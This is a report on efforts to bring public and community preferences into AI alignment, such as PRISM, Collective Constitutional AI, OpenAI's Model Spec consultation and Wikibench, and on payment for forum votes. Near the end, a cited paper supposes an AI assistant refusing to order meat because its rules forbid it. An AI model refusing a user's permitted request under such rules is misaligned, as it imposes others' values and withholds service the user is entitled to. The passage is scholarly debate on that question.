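Kirk and colleagues used the profiles to test how much it matters who gives the feedback. They repeatedly drew random groups of people, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative groups of 100 Americans, but suited non-white people worse.

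No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular one among Americans was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. This is a problem for any project trying to find one set of preferences for a general chatbot, even with well-chosen participants.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so they did not represent the world's population. They chose what to talk about and how to score the answers, but had no control over which developers would use their ratings or for what.

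### Ratings limited by the options

People who rank answers can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every option is secular, the rankings can't show that some people wanted a religious answer.

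The researchers, most of them at Meta, first arranged a survey to find out how often this happens. It covered 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with public speaking, and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's model, Llama.

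They scored people's choices on two scales taken from research on values around the world. One runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales, but the 21 language models they tested gave answers in English that clustered towards the secular and self-expressive ends, in a range that included only 41 per cent of people's scores.

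The other 59 per cent wouldn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis left out the cases where people chose Llama's ordinary answer, and people can like an answer for reasons unrelated to these two scales. Another AI model, GPT-4o, sorted the models' answers, and it was 80 to 91 per cent accurate on examples that the researchers had labelled. Still, people varied so much more than the models did that a good deal of error wouldn't erase the difference.

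As a remedy, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four answers separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

They then tested whether the wider choice affected training. They had GPT-4o choose among answers to PRISM's questions as a person with traditional values would, and trained a small Llama model on its choices. When the options were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, GPT-4o judged the trained model more traditional than the untrained one in 56 per cent of comparisons, not far above chance. When the options came from the new method, the figure was 81 per cent. Asking one model for varied answers had evidently widened the choice more than adding models had.

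Meta used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. The annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices.

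Zhang and colleagues' instructions to annotators began with "Personal Opinion Only" and continued, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Developers often give annotators a rubric, so the resulting data partly reflects what the developer wants. A shared rubric would also have hidden the disagreements that the researchers wanted to study.

A labelling company hired the dataset's annotators individually, and they were instructed to avoid outside influences. So despite its name, the dataset doesn't come from a community of people who know one another and keep up a shared place. The annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English. They could choose many of their own questions, but Llama generated all the answers they compared. In an earlier, smaller study, about 200 people from each country could write the answers they would have liked and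 vote on one another's. This helped the researchers decide which values to concentrate on, so those participants had a little more influence over the design than the people who later supplied the data.

Forums have an advantage here because a member who dislikes every answer can write a better one and let others vote on it.

### A public vote on the rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for rules instead of ratings. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a list of written principles called a constitution. The model writes pairs of responses, and an AI system, in place of a human annotator, picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". People who can change the principles therefore influence a very large number of preference pairs without judging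 any of them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it in race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.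 That is a fair technical point, but removing the statement also kept the public from voting on a question many people would care about.

To select the statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The measure multiplies the estimated levels of agreement in the two groups:

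consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, but 60 per cent of the smaller group does. About 86 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly reduces this problem because a large minority can keep a statement out, but people too few to form their own group don't get that protection. A small religious minority, for instance, might vote like everyone else on most statements and have no way to block the one that matters to it.

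The researchers also made choices that no participant voted on. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, to avoid the risk of disrupting training. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and admitted that such trade-offs need much more human input.

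About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the two models did about equally well in general knowledge and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful but slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

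When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real and the other model declined to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. But the researchers couldn't directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Participants whose principle won a vote therefore couldn't check whether it had any effect.

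The vote didn't bind Anthropic, which trained a model on the public's principles as an experiment and was free to use none of them in its products. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Public comment on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In early 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a fuller attempt to turn public preferences into changes to the Model Spec.

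OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their rankings, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

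The 80 per cent is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Its judgments might therefore have matched people's even where the text of the Model Spec gave little support for them.

OpenAI then looked for ways to bring the document closer to what people wanted. In one approach, a model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how people would want a chatbot to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the answers of a much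 larger group.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". One adopted change, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), allows political content written for a broad audience. The participants therefore helped change the rules for a widely used product, which is more than most of these projects achieved. But OpenAI decided which changes to make, and it warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

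OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the new wording expresses what they meant. It did publish the data, so outsiders can look for preferences that the company overlooked or rejected. In a later statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company said it was still investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

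### Wikipedians label their own edits

None of these projects asked an existing online community to govern data about itself. Kumar and colleagues built COMPO around the preferences of named subreddits, but they used members' votes without asking them. The clearest exception comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers have long used AI tools to find vandalism.

Wikipedians helped train the AI tool ORES by labelling edits as damaging or harmless on a separate website, Wikilabels. The site gave each edit to one person and offered no way to discuss it. For *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Wikipedians about what they would want instead. The interviewees wanted a process that the community leads, that encourages discussion, that fits into their existing work, and that everyone can inspect.

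The researchers built Wikibench to meet these wishes. A Wikipedian checking recent edits can label one on the spot as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. Each person's label stays on record. The edit also has a shared label, which anyone can change, and the software doesn't set it by counting votes. People who disagree are expected to talk until they reach a consensus, as they would over the text of an article.

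Twelve Wikipedians tried Wikibench for a week in 2023 and together labelled 757 edits. The researchers had invited them through Wikipedia's noticeboards and other places where editors meet. A separate group of five then discussed 33 edits that were labelled differently in Wikibench and the old system. Without seeing either set of labels, they mostly agreed with Wikibench's.

The participants soon did more than label edits. After an argument over whether adding too many links damages an article, they rewrote the researchers' definition of damage so that an edit counted as harmless if it made the article neither better nor worse. When they found that administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view, they agreed to remove those edits from the dataset so that everyone could inspect all of it. They also wrote a statement asking people to obtain "a strong consensus" before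 using the data on Wikipedia outside the research project.

In that one week, they had a say in the labels, the rules and the use of the data. The statement has some influence on Wikipedia, where editors are used to working by consensus, but much less elsewhere, because developers can download the public dataset without taking part in any discussion.

The data was meant for testing AI tools, not for training a model on preferences, but one of the tests is relevant to the use of old votes and reverts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed a replacement for ORES that learned from past reverts instead of labels. Its developers found that it did better than ORES in almost every situation when tested against reverts. On the Wikipedians' labels, however, ORES did better, with an AUROC of 0.84 against the replacement's 0.79.

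In one case, a vandal repeatedly undid an edit that removed vandalism. The new tool labeled that edit damaging because it resembled edits that people revert, while ORES and the participants labeled it harmless. Askell and colleagues' 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs also came from reverts, but their filter for suspected vandalism should have removed many such mistakes. Kuo and colleagues warn that votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow can mislead in the same way, because members' recorded actions can differ from what they would say the community wants after discussing it.

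It is still rare for a community to govern its own labels in this way. Kuo and colleagues called Wikibench the first system designed for it, and their trial involved a dozen people unusually committed to the site, some of whom turned down the payment. Wikipedia also has settled habits of reaching consensus, which most forums lack. One participant worried that newcomers would follow the labels of well-known editors, which is a risk wherever people can see one another's judgments. The method is also slow. At the participants' pace, a group of twelve would need about 35 years to label as many edits as Anthropic obtained from the edit history.

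### Consultation without power

Critics of such projects object that people can take part without being able to change anything. Kirk and colleagues say this of their own project, PRISM, where participation "remains thin" because the people who make RLHF possible don't usually share in the benefits or profits. They add that effective participation means "being asked and being heard", and that whether people are heard depends on those who develop, study and regulate the models. University researchers who publish a dataset can't make a company act on it.

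OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use this excuse, because they control both the consultation and the model. Each has given reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI points out that participants judged answers one at a time, without weighing principles against each other or considering wider dangers such as mass political persuasion. For example, a person can reasonably like one persuasive campaign message from a chatbot and still not want it to write millions of them.

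Huang and colleagues defend their method as a step towards a fair procedure. Every participant had the same chance to propose statements and vote, and people may accept principles they disagree with if they consider the process fair. This is a good argument for the vote itself, but it applies less well to the decisions made before and after it. The researchers removed statements, chose the cut-off and merged the results, and Anthropic decided what to adopt. The researchers published their data and code so that others could question these choices.

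Zhang and colleagues make a more modest claim. They describe learning what different people prefer as an intermediate step that a developer must take before it can respect those preferences. Their results support this, since models trained on a narrow set of options learned almost nothing about some common values. However, a developer could still learn what people prefer and then ignore it.

A sample of the public would also struggle to object when that happens, because its members don't know one another and the group breaks up when the study ends. The Wikipedians in the Wikibench trial could return to the same discussion page and complain. A forum's members can too, so they are better placed than a thousand strangers to notice if a developer breaks a promise.

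Developers could give participants somewhat more power without handing over control. OpenAI concedes that the only sure way to know whether a proposed rule reflects people's views is to go back and ask them about the rule and its effects on the model. The company could ask them before its internal review and publish their answers, so that everyone could see when it had overruled them.

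## What paid arrangements have been tried, and who received the money?

Meta paid annotators for the comparisons in its Community Alignment dataset, but nobody paid the Stack Exchange members whose votes Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta used. When developers have paid for forum data, most of the money has gone to the company that runs the site. Wikipedia's foundation also charges AI companies. A few projects have tried to pay contributors directly, and one company lets people use chatbots for free in return for their votes.

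### Reddit's licensing income per member

Reddit (2026) reported "other revenue" of $140.0 million for 2025, up from $15.2 million in 2023, before its first large licensing deals. The category includes more than licensing, so $140.0 million is an upper limit on licensing income. At the end of 2025, the company expected to earn $118.9 million in 2026 from long contracts it had already signed, mostly for content licensing, so licensing probably makes up most of the category.

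How much this comes to per person depends on who counts as a member. Reddit published its daily and weekly visitor numbers for the last quarter of 2025. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of people who commented in each month of 2021.

| Who shares the $140 million | Number of people | Amount each per year |
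|---|---|---|
| Weekly visitors | 471.6 million | $0.30 |
| Daily visitors | 121.4 million | $1.15 |
| Daily visitors who are logged in | 50.7 million | $2.76 |
| People who comment in a given month | about 10 million | about $14 |

The last row divides 2025 revenue by a 2021 count, so the result is too high if more people comment now. Rijo's more recent figures, about $165 million for the year to September 2026 and 130.3 million daily visitors, raise the amount per daily visitor to $1.27.

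An equal division would also pay everyone the same amount, even though people contribute unevenly. Machado and colleagues found that about half of commenters wrote only one comment in a month, while the most active fifth wrote 84 per cent of all comments. If Reddit divided the money by number of comments, and the same 2 million people were the most active all year, they would get an average of about $59 each and the other 8 million would get an average of $2.80.

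Voters are harder to count because Reddit doesn't publish how many there are. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of how people browse the site, found that about half of the users in the study voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions. A fund for voters would need individual voting records, which Reddit holds but doesn't make public. Paying per vote would also encourage people to vote on things they hadn't read.

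The payment per post would be tiny. Reddit gained about a billion posts and comments in the second quarter of 2026 and had $43 million of other revenue (Reddit, 2026). That is about 4 cents per item if licensees are paying only for new material. Spread over the whole archive of 26 billion items, a year of this revenue is less than a cent per item.

Reddit's "other revenue" is large enough to matter if the company spent it on the community as a whole. Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated in 2022 that Reddit's moderators did unpaid work worth at least $3.4 million a year, valuing their time at $20 an hour. The real figure is higher because the estimate covers only work recorded in moderation logs, but other revenue in 2025 was about 40 times their estimate.

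Reddit could afford such spending. It made a profit of $530 million in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 it spent about $235 million buying back shares, more than a year of other revenue. On the earnings call that July, Huffman told investors that licensees use Reddit for training, including post-training "to teach models how to talk". Developers use preference data in post-training, though Huffman didn't mention votes. He said the goal of the deals was to "maximize the value return to Reddit". Analysts asked about licensing several times, but nobody raised the idea of paying members.

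### Wikipedia's paying customers

The Wikimedia Foundation started Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid service for large companies, in 2021. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. Google was already a customer, along with smaller companies such as the search engine Ecosia.

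The text is free to reuse, so these companies are paying for faster and better-organised delivery. Lane Becker, who is responsible for the foundation's earned revenue, describes the service as a version of Wikipedia "tuned" for commercial use, according to techyes' *Wikipedia microsoft meta perplexity ai training wikimedia foundation*. His team takes customers' feature requests and arranges the data to suit them. The free download remains available, so the foundation can raise money from AI developers without shutting out students and archivists.

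Enterprise supplies some data based on editors' judgments as well as their writing. Its customers can get a score that estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted. The foundation trained the model behind the score on past reverts, so a company can buy a prediction of which edits Wikipedians would reject, without consulting any of them.

Income from Wikimedia Enterprise, together with donations, supports contributors and the site's technology, according to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026). Editors receive no payment for their edits. The Wikimedia Foundation announced the 2026 partnerships without financial details, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. In 2022, when Enterprise first had paying customers, it brought in about $3 million, or around 2 per cent of the foundation's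 income. Enterprise's revenue has probably grown a good deal since.

Editors don't vote on Enterprise contracts or on how the foundation spends the proceeds, though they help choose some members of its board. The foundation has committed to keeping Enterprise below 30 per cent of its revenue to avoid depending on commercial customers. Editors also have informal power. In June 2025, the foundation paused a test of AI-written article summaries after many editors objected. They could see that test on the site, but a contract with Amazon changes nothing on the pages they edit, so they would find it harder to notice terms they disliked.

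### Members who pooled their Reddit data

In April 2024, a start-up called Vana helped Reddit members set up a collective to sell their own data. The collective was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. Its founders presented it as a response to Reddit's licensing deals.

To join the collective, a member asked Reddit for a copy of their personal data, which privacy laws in Europe and California require companies to provide, and uploaded it. In return, they received tokens and could vote on proposals, such as whether to license the pooled data to an AI company. More than 140,000 people contributed.

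Reddit's export lists the posts and comments that a member voted on and whether each vote was up or down, so the collective could obtain a record of who preferred what, which public archives lack. Published accounts of the project mention posts, comments, private messages and karma (the points members earn from other people's votes), but not whether anyone trained a model on the votes. Doing so would have been awkward because the export identifies the comments a member voted on without including their text, and most of those comments belong to other people. Members could therefore contribute their preferences without the answers being compared.

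The clearest product was a model that generates Reddit posts. MIT News reported in 2025 that a machine-learning engineer proposed the model, and that members set the terms for its use and kept ownership of it. They had more control over a model trained on their data than any other members described here, but the arrangement didn't give them a reliable income. The tokens were worth only what someone else would pay for them, and neither MIT News nor TechCrunch, which covered the launch, reported a sale to a major AI developer.

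Reddit banned the subreddit where members discussed the project, and a spokesperson accused Vana of exploiting the export system. Reddit argued that its own contracts protect people's data from misuse, while the exports contain private information. The privacy concern was reasonable, because a private message also belongs to the other person in the conversation, who may not have joined the collective. But Reddit also had a commercial interest, since the collective wanted to sell a small part of the data Reddit was selling in bulk.

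The collective's bargaining position was weak even without Reddit's opposition. Its members amounted to about 0.1 per cent of the site's daily visitors. An AI company that wanted complete discussions could get them only from Reddit or from an old archive.

Reddit pays some members directly. Under a programme it introduced in September 2023, eligible members with at least 100 karma could earn roughly a dollar each time another member gave them "gold", an award that members buy. Karma depends on votes, so votes helped decide who could earn money. The money came from other members' purchases, not from AI developers, and members earned nothing for voting.

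### Expert labelling and cooperatives

Skilled people can be paid for similar judgments elsewhere. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. An experienced programmer who compares two pieces of code for Mercor is doing something close to what Stack Overflow members do when they vote. However, the contractor works on assigned tasks to the client's standard, while members vote on whatever they happen to be reading.

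Paid labelling wasn't among the three products Stack Overflow advertised in October 2026, though the company seems well placed to offer its members such work because it knows which of them answer well on which subjects.

A data cooperative is an organisation that its contributors own and govern, usually with one vote each. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores members' health data and lets them choose which research projects may use it. It doesn't pay members for their data, and it puts any surplus back into the service. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected trip and pay records from drivers who worked through apps such as Uber. It sold analyses to city governments and planned to share the profits with the drivers.

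Both cooperatives collected data that members could withhold from buyers. Forum members would have less bargaining power because copies of the Stack Exchange and Reddit archives already circulate. A cooperative could charge for new votes or for data the archives lack, such as members' explanations of why they preferred an answer.

The Mozilla Data Collective, which the Mozilla Foundation opened in 2025, lets communities publish datasets and decide who may download them, for what purposes, and whether to charge. It hosts Common Voice, a large collection of recordings that volunteers made so that speech technology would work in more languages. This arrangement suits a group that has collected its data together and has somebody to act for it. It suits a typical forum less well, because the platform holds the votes and the thousands of members have never chosen a representative.

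### Free chatbots in return for votes

Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, compensates visitors with access to some of the most capable models without a subscription. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. Arena converts the votes into a public ranking with the same Bradley–Terry approach that developers use to train reward models, except that it scores each model instead of each answer.

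Each vote produces a ready-made preference pair. The site warns visitors that it will share their conversations with the companies whose models they use, and that it may publish those conversations. Its 2024 policy was to publish a fifth of its votes periodically and to let developers request early access to the part of that data that involved their own models.

Visitors to Arena know much more about what they are contributing than forum voters do. They judge AI answers on a site built for that purpose and can leave if they dislike the terms. They still have no control over which companies benefit or what the resulting models learn. Knowing how their votes are used also doesn't prevent mistakes, since the vote for a false proof in the example from Alibaba's researchers came from Arena.

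*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, argues that large developers benefit more from these votes than others do. It found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that does this can publish only the best result, which will be partly due to luck. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 openly available models together received about 30 per cent.

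To test how useful such data is, the researchers trained a model with different amounts of it. Arena data improved the model's win rate by up to 112 per cent on a test with similar questions. An AI model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked them that much better.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, including about how often openly available models appeared on the site. It also said that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that this helped developers find the versions people liked best. That is a reasonable purpose and may even benefit visitors, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selective publication, since a developer could run the same tests and publish every score.

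Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It now sells evaluations to AI developers. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported annualized revenue of about $30 million. That is about $6 a year for each of its roughly 5 million monthly users, several times what Reddit earns from licensing per daily visitor, though the comparison is rough because Arena counts users by the month. Users receive their share as free use of the models, which may be worth far more than $6 to people who would otherwise have subscribed, but almost nothing to the rest.

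### What 15 million comparisons would cost

Another way to put a price on forum votes is to ask what a developer would pay to replace them. Suppose a paid annotator needed one minute for each of Alibaba's 15 million Stack Exchange pairs:

15,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 = 250,000 hours

The hourly rates in the Community Alignment study ranged from $28 to $90. At those rates, the work would cost $7 million to $22.5 million, or 47 cents to $1.50 per pair.

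The one-minute assumption matters most and is probably too low. Many answers contain code or mathematics, and checking them properly might take an annotator ten minutes, which would raise the cost to between $70 million and $225 million. Having three people judge each pair would triple that. The estimate also leaves out the labelling company's own costs and, more importantly, the cost of writing the questions and answers.

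But no developer would buy 15 million such comparisons at these prices, because a much smaller number made for the purpose provides most of the same benefit. On the coding test mentioned earlier, Alibaba's largest model did better with about 800,000 purpose-made comparisons and no forum votes than with the votes and about 7,000 purpose-made comparisons. So on that test, the votes were worth less than the other 793,000 comparisons. Making those at one minute each would take about 13,200 hours and cost between $370,000 and $1.2 million.

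This second calculation is rough, because it relies on a single test and the two sets of comparisons differed in more than size. Still, it suggests that the votes saved Alibaba closer to $1 million than $20 million. Other developers can use the same votes, so the industry's total saving could be much larger.

Neither figure is a fair wage for the voters, because replacement cost measures what a developer avoids spending. The voters were reading answers that interested them and clicking an arrow, not working 250,000 hours for Alibaba, and they benefited from everyone else's votes. A single pair may also depend on dozens of votes, so even $1.50 per pair could leave each voter with a few cents. The calculation does show that the votes have commercial value to the developer, who can't dismiss them as worthless when members ask for something in return.

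### Would payment drive volunteers away?

Some opponents of paying forum members fear that payment would make the votes less useful. People who help strangers because they find it satisfying may stop if the site offers them a few cents, and others may join only for the money.

There is good evidence that small payments can do this. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli school students who collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid students collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1 per cent of what they raised collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219. The amounts in the table above, between 30 cents and $14 a year, are uncomfortably close to the kind of payment that reduced collections the most.

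Sun, Dong and McIntyre (2017) found a similar effect in an online community, a setting closer to forum voting than charity collection is. After a shopping site began paying members to write reviews, members with few social ties on the site wrote more than before, while well-connected members wrote less. A forum that paid everyone might therefore gain posts from members with few ties and lose some from the well-connected members who hold it together.

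In one experiment, researchers set up six private subreddits where people discussed 20 political topics over four weeks. Paying people $2 a day increased participation and slightly reduced the dominance of the most active members, according to particlenews' *reddit field experiment shows power users skew political discourse*. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* reports that people who found a discussion toxic or polarised tended to stay silent, while those who were already active tended to comment more when they had the same impression.

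This study shows that money can bring in people who usually only read, which would make a community's preferences more representative. It doesn't show how payment affects long-standing volunteers, because the groups were new and the participants knew that researchers were watching. The payment was also far larger than licensing could support. At $2 a day, a person would earn $730 a year, about 50 times the $14 that Reddit's licensing income would provide for each commenter.

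So the objection is strong against paying forum members a little for each vote or post, but much weaker against other ways of using the money. A platform could pay for better moderation tools, fund projects that members choose or hire some of them for separate labelling work, without putting a price on ordinary contributions. It could also offer recognition, which costs almost nothing. In an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, Jana Gallus (2017) gave a symbolic award to randomly chosen new editors. The share still editing the following month was about 20 per cent higher among them than among those who received no award.

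## Should the people whose votes are used have a say, and what kind?

Money and awards can reward members but don't give them any control over what a developer does with their votes. There are several reasons to think members should have some control, and these reasons support different kinds of control.

In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish two ways of having a say in an online community. Affective voice is an attempt to persuade whoever holds power, such as a complaint or a petition. Effective voice, such as a vote, produces a binding result through a process everyone can see. They value both, but find that platforms offer plenty of debate and very few binding votes.

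By this standard, OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec was affective, because the company was not bound by what it heard. An upvote is a mixed case, since it helps move an answer up the page but gives the voter no power over the voting record.

### Members made something valuable

People who help make something valuable usually deserve some of the benefit. Developers value forum votes enough to train on millions of them, so the members who cast those votes seem to deserve something in return. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument as part of their case for a "Right to AI". They hold that people produce data socially and should therefore own and manage it collectively. They warn of "data enclosure", in which companies sell public knowledge and return nothing to the communities that produced it.

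Helping to make something rarely gives a person control over it, or even a payment. A teacher, for example, has no claim on a former pupil's salary. Members also benefited at the time, because other people's votes helped them find good answers. And the votes would be worth little without the people who wrote the answers and the platform that stored them.

This is a good reply to members who want to control the votes or receive their full value, but a weaker one to members who want a modest return, especially from a platform that sells the data. Suppose neighbours fill a free library with their own books, and the owner of the building starts charging companies to copy them. The neighbours can reasonably ask for part of the fee, even though the owner paid for the building. A researcher who uses the votes without selling them owes members less, perhaps only an acknowledgement.

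### Votes moved to another setting

Another argument relies on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that fit the setting it came from. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about symptoms expects the doctor not to tell the patient's employer.

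Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features. The last of them, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes from one party to another. Training on forum votes changes three of the five:

| Feature | When a member votes | When a developer trains on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | The voter and the answer's author | The same people |
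| Sender | The voter | The platform, or whoever copied the archive |
| Recipient | Other readers | An AI developer |
| Type of information | A judgment of an answer | The same judgment |
| Transmission principle | Members volunteer it to help one another | Sale or bulk copying |

These changes create a presumption against the new use, but a developer can overcome it. Nissenbaum would compare the old and new practices by their effects on people's interests, on wider ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the original setting. A coding assistant trained on a programming forum's votes may serve the forum's purpose by helping beginners, but it undermines that purpose if it also leads people to stop posting, as ChatGPT did on Stack Overflow.

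The theory fits votes imperfectly because it concerns personal information, and a developer usually receives only totals. Nissenbaum also concedes that the theory can't deal with raw signals that have no meaning, such as mouse clicks. An upvote does have a meaning, since readers take it as a judgment. But a voter who objects will probably object to how the developer uses the total, and use isn't one of the five features. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and she is "increasingly persuaded" that she should. With that addition, the argument covers vote totals as well as individual voting records.

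Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, raises a practical objection. When a technology is new, a judge applying contextual integrity has to compare it with some older setting. A developer's lawyers could compare a forum to a published opinion poll, while the forum's members could compare it to a support group. Diamantis expects companies to win most of these disputes because they have more money and more experience in court.

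That is a reason not to make the theory a legal test, but it doesn't show that moving votes from a forum to a training set is harmless. A platform can remove much of the uncertainty by telling people before they vote who may use their votes and for what, and by letting them refuse. Nissenbaum wouldn't consider this enough, because notice and choice can't make an inappropriate use appropriate. But voters should at least get notice, because they can't object to a use they never hear about.

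### A community should interpret its own norms

Members of a forum such as r/AskHistorians have spent years working out what counts as a good answer there. An outsider who trains a reward model on their votes is interpreting those standards. If a community has the right to run its own affairs, it should have some power over who interprets its standards and how. Wu and colleagues found that Stack Exchange's members wanted this kind of role in governance.

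However, outsiders interpret communities all the time. A sociologist doesn't need a forum's permission to write about its norms, and requiring permission would protect communities from criticism. It is also unclear who would speak for the forum. Gerard and Volkova warn that what a community accepts reflects "those who are most able or willing to participate", as well as the power of moderators and the design of the site. If the community were given a say, its most active members could easily end up speaking for everyone.

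Describing a community still differs from building a product that imitates it. A book about r/AskHistorians leaves readers free to visit the forum and disagree with the author. A chatbot presented as answering the way the forum would may take the forum's place, and its mistakes may damage the forum's reputation. This difference is a reason to give members power over the release of their voting record and the use of the community's name. It gives them little claim over a general chatbot in which their votes are a small part of the training data.

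Communities can reduce the problem of who speaks for the forum by electing representatives or drawing a jury of members at random. A small group can also settle disagreements by discussion, as in the Wikibench trial, but that is much harder for a forum with a million members.

### The model affects people

The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to an intuition: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life."

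The all-affected principle is an awkward argument for giving forum voters a say, because the people most affected by a chatbot's behaviour are usually its users and the people they deal with. A member who voted in 2012 and never uses the chatbot may hardly be affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that a say based on interests need not be equal. Under the principle, voters have a claim mainly if they use the model themselves or if it harms their forum.

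The principle also seems false as a general rule. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a person choosing whom to marry. Rejected suitors may suffer badly, but they have no right to vote on the choice. At most, the person choosing should consider their feelings. Valentini argues that no single principle settles who should decide, because the answer depends on the activity's purpose and on what is practical. *Proximity Principle Adieu* adds that the principle covers who should vote on matters that call for a vote, but not which matters those are.

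*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines a narrower argument that avoids the suitor example. If an AI assistant refuses to order meat because its rules forbid it, the people who wrote the rules have imposed their values on the user. If the user can easily buy meat some other way, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, it may be real coercion, and the people who chose the rules need to justify it.

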